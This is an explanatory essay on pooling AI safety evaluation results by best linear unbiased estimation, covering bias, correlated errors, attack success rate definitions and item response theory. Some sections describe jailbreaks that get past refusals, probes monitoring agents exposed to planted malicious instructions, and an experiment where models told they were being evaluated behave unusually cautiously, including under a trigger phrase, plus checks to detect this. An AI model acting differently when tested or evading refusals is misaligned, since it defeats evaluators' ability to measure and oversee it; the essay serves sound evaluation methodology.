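# Combining AI Safety Evaluations by Best Linear Unbiased Estimation, and What Happens When the Evaluations Are Biased

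## Benchmarks, red teams and probes as measuring instruments

Best linear unbiased estimation (BLUE) combines several measurements of one quantity into a weighted average. Among all weighted averages that are right on average, it has the smallest random error. Physicists use it to pool measurements of a particle's mass from separate experiments. People who test AI models face a problem that looks similar, because they measure how often a model behaves harmfully in several ways and need to combine the results. The method carries over only if the results measure the same quantity, each is right on average, and the analyst knows how large their errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

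Benchmarks, red-team exercises and probes are instruments, meaning procedures that produce a number about a model. A reading is the number an instrument produces on one occasion.

### What each instrument returns

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts. The tester runs the model on all of them, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether each response is harmful. The result is usually the share of responses that pass or fail. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on such shares, and that 68% test single exchanges rather than conversations.

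Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results released with the model, contains a typical example. The company gave the model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted the responses that did not facilitate the harm. The harmless share was 94.67% (± 0.73%) when testers reached the model directly, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the claude.ai website, where standing safety instructions precede the user's message. The harmful shares were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference for the same model, so a rate of harmful responses means little unless the test conditions are stated.

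In a red-team exercise, people or programs try to make the model misbehave. In a pilot evaluation report, NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a test of whether an application keeps to its guardrails under adversarial prompting or stress testing. The exercise naturally produces transcripts of successful attacks, but measuring how often attacks succeed also requires the number of attempts. In a questionnaire, NIST asked each red teamer how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded. The attack success rate is the second number divided by the first. Automated attackers make the counting easier. The security firm Gray Swan ran one against Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and, according to Anthropic, extracted useful information for two of the 200. A team that stops once an attack works has found a real weakness, but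 it needs a set of attempts chosen beforehand to report a rate.

A probe is a simple classifier that developers train to recognise some property, such as harmful content, in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. Probes are appealing largely because they reuse computation that the model performs anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that separate classifiers that read the text add delay and cost, and presents probes as an alternative for Google's models.

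A probe gives each request or response a score. To get a count, the operator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the scores of harmful requests overlap with those of legitimate requests on the same topic, so lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more legitimate ones. The share of requests flagged therefore can't be taken as the share that are harmful. One monitor in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) flagged a request for four synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay, though the open model Llama-3-8B answered it.

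Converting flags into a rate takes two more numbers: the detection rate *d*, the share of harmful cases that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of harmless cases that it flags. If *p* is the harmful share and *a* the flagged share, then

a = d·p + f·(1 − p), and so p = (a − f) / (d − f).

Suppose *d* is 80%, *f* is 5%, and the probe flags 9.5% of conversations. The harmful share is then (9.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 6.0%. This estimate is sensitive to *f*. If the false-alarm rate in real use were 7%, the same flag rate would imply a harmful share of only 3.4%.

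Errors of that size do occur. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AI agents that had read planted malicious instructions. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. Another probe scored 0.922 at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The agent ran on a small model and 38 cases are few, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they illustrate that a probe can rank cases well and still give inaccurate counts at a fixed threshold. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether one counts checks or whole tasks. Gao calculates that with a 5% rate per check and ten independent checks in a task, 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm.

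### The target and a running example

The target quantity, or estimand, is the exactly defined number that the readings are meant to estimate. In the example used from here on, it is the share of requests of a defined kind, as they arrive in real use, that the model answers harmfully. The kind of request sets the denominator, and different legitimate choices of denominator can give rates that differ by orders of magnitude. For example, Yu and colleagues consider Claude 3 Haiku, an older model that failed to refuse 4.9% of benchmark prompts about hate and toxicity. Such requests made up about 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations, so the estimated rate per query of any kind is roughly 7 in 100,000.

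The table below shows invented readings from the three instruments. The standard error is the typical size of the random part of a reading's error, and the last column gives raw counts that would produce roughly these values.

| Instrument | Reading (%) | Standard error (percentage points) | Counts that would give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4.0 | 0.5 | 60 harmful answers to 1,500 prompts |
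| Red team (a sampled set of attempts) | 8.0 | 2.0 | 15 successes in 188 attempts |
| Probe (converted to a rate) | 6.0 | 1.0 | 143 flags in 1,500 conversations |

The benchmark and the probe use the same number of cases here, but the probe's standard error is twice as large because of the conversion. Dividing by *d* − *f* magnifies the random error in the flagged share, even if *d* and *f* are exactly right.

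### Why anyone would want one number

If a rule allowed release only when the model answers fewer than 5% of such requests harmfully, the model would pass on the benchmark and fail on the other two instruments. A developer could quote the 4.0% and a critic the 8.0%, and a regulator with only the list would have to decide by informal judgment.

A bare list also doesn't show how surprising the disagreement is. If the errors are independent, the 4.0-point gap between benchmark and red team has a standard error of √(0.5² + 2.0²), or about 2.1 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in twenty, so the gap is suspicious but not conclusive. The list also wastes information, because a properly weighted average of several noisy readings of one quantity estimates it more precisely than the best single reading.

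NIST has already built a combined index. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for scripted model testing, red teaming and field testing with ordinary users. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain how a "measurement tree" summarises the results level by level into a risk score from 0 to 10. The overall score is the highest of the scores from the three kinds of testing. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so its overall score was 6.30. Its model-testing script had eight prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples.

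Taking the maximum is a sensible precaution against averaging away a serious problem. But when the readings all measure the same quantity, the maximum tends to overestimate it, because it tends to select the reading with the largest upward error. With three independent, unbiased readings, each with a standard error of 1, the largest exceeds the true value by about 0.85 on average. The pilot scores also had no measure of uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues declined to rank the models.

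Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and argue for reporting capability, behavioural robustness and governance disclosure as separate layers of evidence instead of merging them into a single safety score. In *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, NIST promised that even its own index would be a tree, "not a single real-valued score", so that the parts would stay visible. The objection to merging seems right for layers this different, because an average of a capability score and a disclosure score is not an estimate of anything. The case for BLUE is limited to combining several estimates of the same share, and it is a separate question whether a benchmark, a red team and a probe ever provide such estimates.

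### Random error and bias

In an example where the true harmful share is known to be 10%, a tester runs an instrument many times, with fresh prompts each time. The readings average 7%, so the instrument's bias, its average reading minus the target, is −3 points. Single readings scatter around 7% with a standard error of 2 points, and the square of that, 4, is the variance. Mean squared error is variance plus squared bias, or 4 + 9 = 13. Its square root, 3.6 points, is the typical distance between a reading and the truth.

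Suppose the tester now uses four times as many prompts. The standard error of a share *p* from *n* independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling *n* halves it, here from 2 points to 1. The mean squared error drops from 13 to 10. More prompts can bring it close to 9 but never below, because they don't change the bias of −3 points, whose square is 9. A very large benchmark with this bias gives a precise, reproducible figure that is 3 points too low.

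Error bars calculated from the number of test items cover only random error. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) measured how much systematic error they can miss. They ran seven small open models on eight tasks, using each question's original wording and many natural rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by up to 15 percentage points. These were tests of ability, and larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but the mechanism applies to any instrument that uses one fixed wording for each question.

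*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports tests of an estimator that pools human and automatic scores. In one set of tests, intervals designed to contain the truth 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time. The shortfall came partly from an unstable estimate of the random error and partly from bias. Once the researchers fixed the width of the intervals and subtracted the measured bias, coverage rose to about 95%.

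Even the random error depends on what is being estimated. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Suppose the model in the running example answers the same 60 of the 1,500 prompts harmfully every time. Its rate on the 1,500 prompts is exactly 4.0%, with no sampling error. As an estimate for the wider population, 4.0% still has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, because another 1,500 prompts would have given a somewhat different count.

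NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of that publication, compares models on a set of hard science questions and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the distinction can change the conclusion of a comparison. It also says that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but gives wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. The wider population of prompts is the relevant one for the running example. Those prompts are still like the benchmark's, and any difference between them and the requests that arrive in real use is bias, which no standard error includes.

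Published results often don't include even the random part of the uncertainty. The benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed typically report a single figure with no confidence interval. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a review of fairness tests for AI hiring tools, 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an earlier review of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

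Reported intervals don't all cover the same sources of error. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is unusually explicit that its 95% intervals reflect variation across prompts or test items, but not noise in the judge's labels or differences between training runs. Treating such an interval as the whole random error when combining evaluations gives that result too much weight.

### Errors that move together

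Covariance describes how the errors of two readings move together. It is the average product of the two errors, each measured from its own instrument's average. Suppose that over four repetitions the benchmark's errors are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the probe's are +2, +2, −2 and −2. Every product is 2, so the covariance is 2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard errors, 1 and 2, gives a correlation of 1. Correlation always lies between −1 and 1. If the probe's errors were instead +2, −2, +2 and −2, the products would sum to 0, so the covariance and correlation would both be 0.

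How much a second reading helps depends on how strongly its error is correlated with the first reading's error. If two readings each have a variance of 4, their average has a variance of 2 when their errors are uncorrelated, 3 when the correlation is 0.5, and 4 when the correlation is 1, in which case the second reading adds nothing. Two instruments that share some of their prompts tend to have correlated errors.

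BLUE takes as input the error covariance matrix *V*, which has variances on the diagonal and covariances everywhere else. For the benchmark, red team and probe of the running example, the diagonal entries are 0.25, 4.00 and 1.00, the squares of the standard errors. The covariance between two instruments is their correlation multiplied by both standard errors, so a correlation of 0.5 between benchmark and red team would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.5. Testers who run each instrument once, on its own, can estimate the variances from their counts, but not the covariances.

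## How best linear unbiased estimation sets the weights

Two readings are enough to show where the weights come from. Take the benchmark (4.0%, variance 0.25) and the probe (6.0%, variance 1.00), and suppose for now that their errors are independent. Give the benchmark a weight *w* and the probe the remainder, 1 − *w*. Multiplying a reading by *w* multiplies its variance by *w*², and the variances of independent errors add, so the variance of the weighted average is

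0.25·w² + 1.00·(1 − w)².

Putting all the weight on the benchmark gives a variance of 0.25. An even split gives 0.31, so the plain average of the two readings is less precise than the benchmark alone. The variance is lowest where its slope, 0.5*w* − 2(1 − *w*), is zero, which is at *w* = 0.8. At that weight, the variance is 0.20 and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 6.0, or 4.4%. The benchmark gets four times the probe's weight because its variance is a quarter of the probe's.

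### Why the weights must sum to 1

Using *w* and 1 − *w* builds in a condition that deserves a closer look. Write each reading as θ + *b* + *e*, where θ is the target quantity, *b* is the instrument's bias and *e* is a random error that averages zero. Over many repetitions, the weighted average then has the mean

θ·(sum of the weights) + (weighted sum of the biases).

If every bias is zero, the second term is zero, and the mean equals θ for every possible θ only if the weights sum to 1. If the weights summed to 0.9, estimates of a true rate of 10% would average 9%.

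Requiring the weights to sum to 1 therefore keeps the combined estimate unbiased only if the separate estimates are unbiased. *How to Combine Correlated Estimates of a Single Physical Quantity* (Lyons, Gibaut and Clifford, 1988) states that this condition "follows from our assumption" that they are. If the separate estimates are biased, the weighted sum of their biases remains in the combined estimate, and no later step of the procedure removes it.

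### The general formula

For any number of readings, with errors that may be correlated, the variance of the weighted average is *w*′*Vw*, where *w* is the column of weights, *w*′ is the same list written as a row, and *V* is the error covariance matrix. This is the sum of the entries of *V*, each multiplied by the weights of the two instruments it belongs to. The best weights make this sum as small as possible while adding up to 1, a constraint written *u*′*w* = 1, where *u* is a column of ones.

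The standard tool for a minimum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that stands for the constraint. Setting the derivatives of w′Vw − 2λ(u′w − 1) to zero gives

Vw = λu.

Each entry of *Vw* is the covariance between one reading's error and the combined estimate's error, and at the optimum these covariances are all equal. Otherwise, shifting a little weight from a reading with a higher covariance to one with a lower covariance would reduce the variance of the combined estimate.

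Multiplying both sides by *V*⁻¹, the inverse of *V*, gives w = λV⁻¹u. The weights sum to 1 only if λ = 1 / (u′V⁻¹u), so

w = V⁻¹u / (u′V⁻¹u), and the variance of the combined estimate is 1 / (u′V⁻¹u).

No other set of weights that sums to 1 gives a lower variance. If the weights change by any amounts *d* that sum to zero, the variance becomes w′Vw + 2d′Vw + d′Vd. The middle term is 2λ times the sum of the changes, which is zero, and the last term is itself a variance, so it can't be negative.

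For two readings with correlation ρ, the formula is short enough to use by hand. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives it in a form that makes the first reading's weight

(σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ + σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors. If the errors of the benchmark and the probe had a correlation of 0.25, the benchmark's weight would rise from 0.80 to 0.875, the estimate would fall from 4.4% to 4.25%, and the standard error would grow from 0.45 to 0.48 points. At a correlation of 0.5 the probe's weight would reach zero, and beyond that it would turn negative.

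When the errors are independent, *V* is zero off the diagonal. Each weight is then proportional to 1/variance, and the combined variance is 1 divided by the sum of those inverse variances.

### The running example with independent errors

| Instrument | Reading (%) | Variance | 1/variance | Weight | Weight × reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 76% | 3.05 |
| Red team | 8.0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 5% | 0.38 |
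| Probe | 6.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19% | 1.14 |
| Combined | | 0.19 | 5.25 | 100% | 4.57 |

The combined estimate is 4.57%, with a standard error of √0.19, or 0.44 percentage points. The rule allows release below 5%, so the model passes on the estimate alone. But a 95% interval (about two standard errors either way) runs from 3.7% to 5.4%, so the data don't exclude a rate above the limit.

The gain in precision is modest. The tester could also get from 0.50 to 0.44 by adding about 470 prompts to the benchmark's 1,500. The 1,500 probed conversations add as much precision as 375 more benchmark prompts would, and the 188 red-team attempts add as much as 94 would.

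The weights depend only on the sizes of the random errors, not on how realistic an instrument is or how worrying its result is. If the red team had succeeded in 16% of its attempts instead of 8%, with the same standard error, the combined estimate would have risen only to 4.95%, and the model would still have passed.

To detect such cases, Lyons and colleagues check whether the inputs agree. They take the squared difference between each reading and the combined value, divide it by that reading's variance, and add up the results. For the readings in the table, the sum is 1.31 + 2.94 + 2.04 = 6.29. If all three instruments were unbiased, with independent and roughly normal errors, a sum at least that large would arise about 4% of the time. If the red-team reading were 16%, the sum would be 35, which chance could not credibly explain. A large sum can give reason to doubt the inputs, but the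 formula for the weights does not take it into account.

### What "best", "linear" and "unbiased" promise

"Best" means having the smallest variance among weighted averages that are right on average. Estimates outside that class can have a smaller total error. For example, an analyst who always answers "5%" gives an estimate with no variance. If the true rate is 4.8%, the squared error is 0.04, well below BLUE's 0.19, but if the true rate is 10%, the squared error is 25.

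*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a close relative of BLUE with estimators of every kind, including biased and nonlinear ones. When the covariance matrix is known, no other estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error across all the distributions with that matrix. Using only unbiased weighted averages therefore doesn't increase the worst-case error, though it may increase the error in a favourable case.

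"Linear" means that the estimate is a weighted sum whose weights don't depend on the readings. This excludes the median and the maximum that NIST used in its pilot index. Some excluded estimators are good. For example, if errors follow the Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than the normal, the median of many equally precise readings has about half the variance of their mean.

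Bruce Hansen proposed in a 2022 article that the word "linear" be dropped from the Gauss-Markov theorem. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer (2022) replied in *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?* that, under the usual conditions, the theorem is false without it. Hansen's main version holds because it requires an estimator to be unbiased under every possible covariance matrix, and they prove that only linear estimators meet this requirement, so his version still covers only linear estimators. In practice, BLUE beats other weighted averages, but whether it beats a median depends on the shape of the error distribution.

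Nisius (2020) explains in *BLUE* that the combined estimate is unbiased in the sense that, over a large number of repetitions, the mean of the combined results equals the true value, provided that the input estimators are unbiased. If all three instruments in the running example are unbiased, their plain average, 6.0%, is also an unbiased estimate, but its standard error of 0.76 points is larger than that of the best linear unbiased estimate, 4.57%.

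The derivation used only the errors' means, variances and covariances. It doesn't require the errors to follow a normal distribution, which is convenient for shares calculated from small counts. If the errors are normal, BLUE is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed readings most probable, because the normal likelihood is highest where the scaled sum of squares is smallest. No unbiased estimator, linear or not, then has a smaller variance. The 95% interval above does assume approximate normality, because the standard error alone doesn't determine how often an estimate misses by more than two standard errors.

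### From Gauss to particle physics

The Gauss–Markov theorem covers the special case in which the errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In that case, the best linear unbiased estimator is ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line to data. For repeated readings of one quantity, the least squares estimate is the plain average.

Markov's share in the Gauss–Markov theorem is doubtful. According to *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018), Carl Friedrich Gauss justified least squares by minimal variance in 1823, and Andrey Markov defended that justification in 1899. The statistician Jerzy Neyman credited the theorem to Markov in 1934. *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) recounts that Neyman later admitted he had "inadvertently contributed" to the confusion, but the theorem kept both names.

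Alexander Aitken extended the theorem in 1935 to errors of unequal size and to correlated errors. The formula for *w* above is Aitken's result for a single quantity.

Particle physicists adopted the method after Lyons and colleagues applied it in 1988 to the lifetime of the charged D meson, a short-lived particle. One experiment at CERN had produced four estimates: 0.95, 1.19, 1.11 and 0.89 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The four analyses used overlapping sets of particle decays, so an unusually long-lived particle could raise several estimates at once. To find the covariances, the physicists simulated the whole experiment 100 times, ran all four analyses on each simulation and recorded how the results varied together.

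The weights were 0.14, 0.47, 0.35 and 0.04, and the combined lifetime was 1.12 ± 0.11 picoseconds. The fourth estimate was almost as precise as the first, but it added little because its errors were more correlated with those of the other three. If the physicists had ignored the correlations and weighted by inverse variance, the fourth estimate would have received a weight of 0.19. The combined lifetime would have been 1.06 ± 0.08 picoseconds, with an error bar about a third too small.

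The method suits a field where separate teams publish a value and an uncertainty but not always the full likelihood. Nisius lists users of a BLUE software package in all four large collaborations at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and cites its use in the first worldwide combination of top quark mass measurements.

Physicists are still extending best linear unbiased estimation. Dado, Owen and Pinamonti (2026), in *Combinations of measurements that are simultaneous fits of parameters of interest*, combine experiments' estimates of the quantity of interest together with each experiment's estimates of its own sources of systematic error. In a constructed example, this cut the combined result's uncertainty from 0.12 to 0.10, because one experiment's better estimate of a shared error source improved the other experiment's measurement. They also tested an alternative program on simulated data and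 found that it understated the uncertainty.

Outside physics, *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses the formula to combine estimates of how one decision rule would perform, calculated from data collected under another.

### Use in AI evaluation

No published safety evaluation appears to have combined its results by BLUE. When evaluators do combine results, they use simpler rules. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a public tool built around the European Union's code of practice for AI, grades models from F− to A+ on each risk. Users can switch between an average and a worst-case score, and they can adjust the weight of capability in the final score with a slider. Users choose that weight by judgment, whereas BLUE would calculate the weights from the sizes of the errors.

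*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out a limit on how much confidence in safety a clean benchmark result can justify. It describes how to combine such limits across benchmarks, studies of a model's internals and trials with human users as "an open research subject".

The methods closest to BLUE in AI evaluation combine judges' scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, weight the scores of several language-model judges by inverse variance. The variances are not known beforehand, so every judge first scores every response a few times. The procedure estimates the variances from the scatter in these scores, then allocates the remaining budget accordingly. On simulated data and on ratings of general response quality, it estimated scores more accurately than an even split of the budget did. Lee and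 colleagues call the assumption of unbiased judges an idealisation and note that leftover bias and dependence between judges can matter in practice.

They also prove that when judges are independent and unbiased, with known costs and variances, the best plan can spend all the money for each response on one judge, the one with the lowest product of cost and variance. By the same logic, a tester who believed that the benchmark and the red team were both unbiased estimates of one rate should hire the red team only if an attempt cost less than half as much as a benchmark prompt, since 188 attempts are as informative as 94 prompts. Few developers would accept that advice, because they pay for red teams when they suspect that the benchmark misses something and is therefore biased.

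Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models vote on what one sentence implies about another and on which of two answers is better. To account for correlation between the judges' errors, Kohli derived weights from the inverse of their error correlation matrix, much as BLUE uses *V*⁻¹. On one task these weights closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On another they did worse than a simple majority vote, and Kohli left them out of the main comparison as unstable.

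Cowen-Breen and colleagues use the method closest in form to BLUE. They combine scores from several automated raters to find the linear unbiased estimate with the smallest variance, and they include a trusted score for some of the cases to keep the estimate unbiased. Their raters all judge the same model's responses, so they avoid the harder problem of combining a benchmark, a red team and a probe.

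### The argument in three premises

The case for combining safety evaluations by BLUE can now be set out in full.

1. The readings estimate one target quantity, on one scale.
2. Each reading is right on average.
3. The variances and covariances of the errors are known.

Therefore the weights V⁻¹u / (u′V⁻¹u) give an estimate that is right on average, and no other weighted average with that property has a smaller variance.

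The conclusion follows from the premises by algebra, so any objection has to be to a premise. If only the third premise is false, an analyst who fixes the weights beforehand, and makes them sum to 1, still gets an estimate that is right on average, but it is less precise than it could be and its reported standard error is wrong. The assurance that the estimate is right on average weakens if the analyst estimates *V* from the same readings because, as Lista points out, the weights then depend on the results. If the second premise is false, the estimate is wrong on average, and the standard error does not reflect this.

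Part of satisfying the first premise is routine conversion. A benchmark result of 96% harmless responses must be entered as 4% harmful, and a probe's flag rate must be converted to a rate of harmful cases. The harder part is specifying which rate to estimate. Until the testers do that, there is no basis for calling the red team's 8.0% too high or too low.

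## Whether the evaluations measure the same quantity

In the running example, the red team's 8.0% is twice the benchmark's 4.0%, and a difference in how they count harmful responses could explain the whole gap. Suppose the model answers each request harmfully 4% of the time. A benchmark that sends each prompt once will give about 4%. A red team that sends each request twice, and counts a success if either response is harmful, will report about 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. Both figures are correct, but they estimate different quantities, so a weighted average of them does not estimate either quantity.

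### Success per try and success per goal

The discrepancy grows quickly with the number of tries. An attack that works on 1% of tries succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Both numbers are correct for the same model and attack. Their plain average, 32%, is the chance of success within just under 40 tries, a quantity that neither evaluation was meant to measure.

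*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that it makes sense to compare the quantities behind the rates. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its quantity. The paper illustrates conceptual coherence with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

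To define the quantity that an attack success rate measures, a tester has to specify which harmful goals the attacker pursues and in what proportions, what counts as success, and what the attacker knows and what resources they have. The tester also has to specify how to turn several tries at a goal into one result. Pooling evaluations with BLUE requires that they measure the same quantity, which is a stricter condition than being comparable.

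Published studies break these rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's refusals, on the open model Llama 2. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. For the first jailbreak, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful prompt and kept the one that looked most harmful. For the second, they generated only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed 98% of the time under the first procedure.

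The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ converts a one-try success rate into a rate for *K* tries only if every prompt has the same chance *p* of succeeding on each try. Suppose the average chance per try is 1%. If every prompt has that chance, 63% succeed within 100 tries, but if one prompt in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, only 1% succeed, however many tries the attacker makes. A one-try rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any 100-try rate from 1% to 63%.

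Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the randomness with which Llama 2 chose its words, the one-try rate stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries kept rising, because more prompts gained a small chance of success. Converting between the two rates therefore requires the results for each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many papers don't define their rate clearly.

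Measurements can be invalid even when the definitions agree. One study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities that supposedly violated the company's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts and judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one, be borderline for seven and not violate it for two. Judges that make more mistakes on one model than on another also distort comparisons. These failures are biases, so they violate the second premise of the argument for BLUE, whereas a mismatch between one try and a hundred violates the first.

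### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

Results from many models provide another test of whether benchmarks measure the same quantity. If two benchmarks do, models that score high on one should score high on the other, apart from noise, so a weak or negative correlation is strong evidence that they don't. A strong correlation doesn't prove that they do, since one-try and 100-try rates could rank models identically and still differ by a factor of 63.

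Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a test taker and each prompt as a question. The probability that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

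where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. (θ here is a position on an abstract scale, not a harmful share.) A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 95% of the time when *a* is 3.

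Rivera and colleagues fitted this model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model up to eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could produce the observed correlations, on the 134 language models with a valid score on every prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Each benchmark had at least 200 prompts, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain why a single factor accounted for less than half the variance.

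| Factor | Benchmarks | What earns a high score | What scores the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language models |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Truthful answers; refusing harmful requests | Similarity model; classifier |
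| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling sensitive health requests | Text matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, which makes them the best candidates for pooling. Each had a correlation between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. AHB, which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests written in unusual styles, had a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

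The factor names call for some caution, because five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test refusal of harmful requests but fall into three different groups. The groups also match the scoring methods. Language models score all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, and text matching scores both benchmarks on the contextual harm factor. Part of the structure may therefore come from the scoring methods rather than the models' behaviour. Scoring can't easily explain the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, though, because language models score that benchmark too. Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not as validated constructs.

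### Improbable response patterns

Item response theory can also be used to check individual scores. A model that passes hard prompts should usually pass easy ones. If it fails many easy prompts and passes many hard ones, its overall score may look normal, but the pattern is improbable for a model of that ability. Educational testers use these "person-fit" checks to look for cheating and careless answers.

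To test the check, Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every prompt, some only for the category of harm they handled worst, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The check caught 90% of the runs with the instruction in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with the instruction on every prompt, because a model that is more cautious on every prompt looks just like a stricter model.

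Comparing a model's ability on 40 prompts with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. However, each combination of instruction and wording had only about ten runs. The models were also just following an instruction, and Rivera and colleagues did not show that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them. A tester has good reason to leave a flagged score out of a combined estimate, but a score that passes may still come from a model that was unusually cautious throughout the test, especially if there is no earlier estimate to compare it with.

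### HarmBench on its own

A single benchmark may also measure several things. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets that might measure a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, all from HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts on average, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had results from 81 models on 398 prompts.

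They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted item response models to the rest, and measured how well each model predicted the hidden responses using log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome). Lower is better. The standard model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.470. The best model with one ability, which also allowed for a minimum pass rate on each prompt, had 0.322, and a model with three abilities had 0.258. These correspond to typical probabilities of 63%, 72% and 77% for the actual outcome.

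The fairest comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The 0.470 is a weak benchmark for the single-ability view because an even simpler one-ability model, in which all prompts discriminate equally, reached 0.330. The three abilities covered direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two had a correlation of 0.79, but their correlations with the copyright ability were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised it.

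Without the copyright prompts, the model with separate abilities still predicted better, but by less. Log-loss was 0.293 with one ability and 0.278 with two, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 75% and 76% for the observed outcomes. A tester who wants one harmful-response rate from HarmBench should therefore leave out the copyright prompts first. Combining the direct and contextual requests seems a much smaller mistake than including those prompts.

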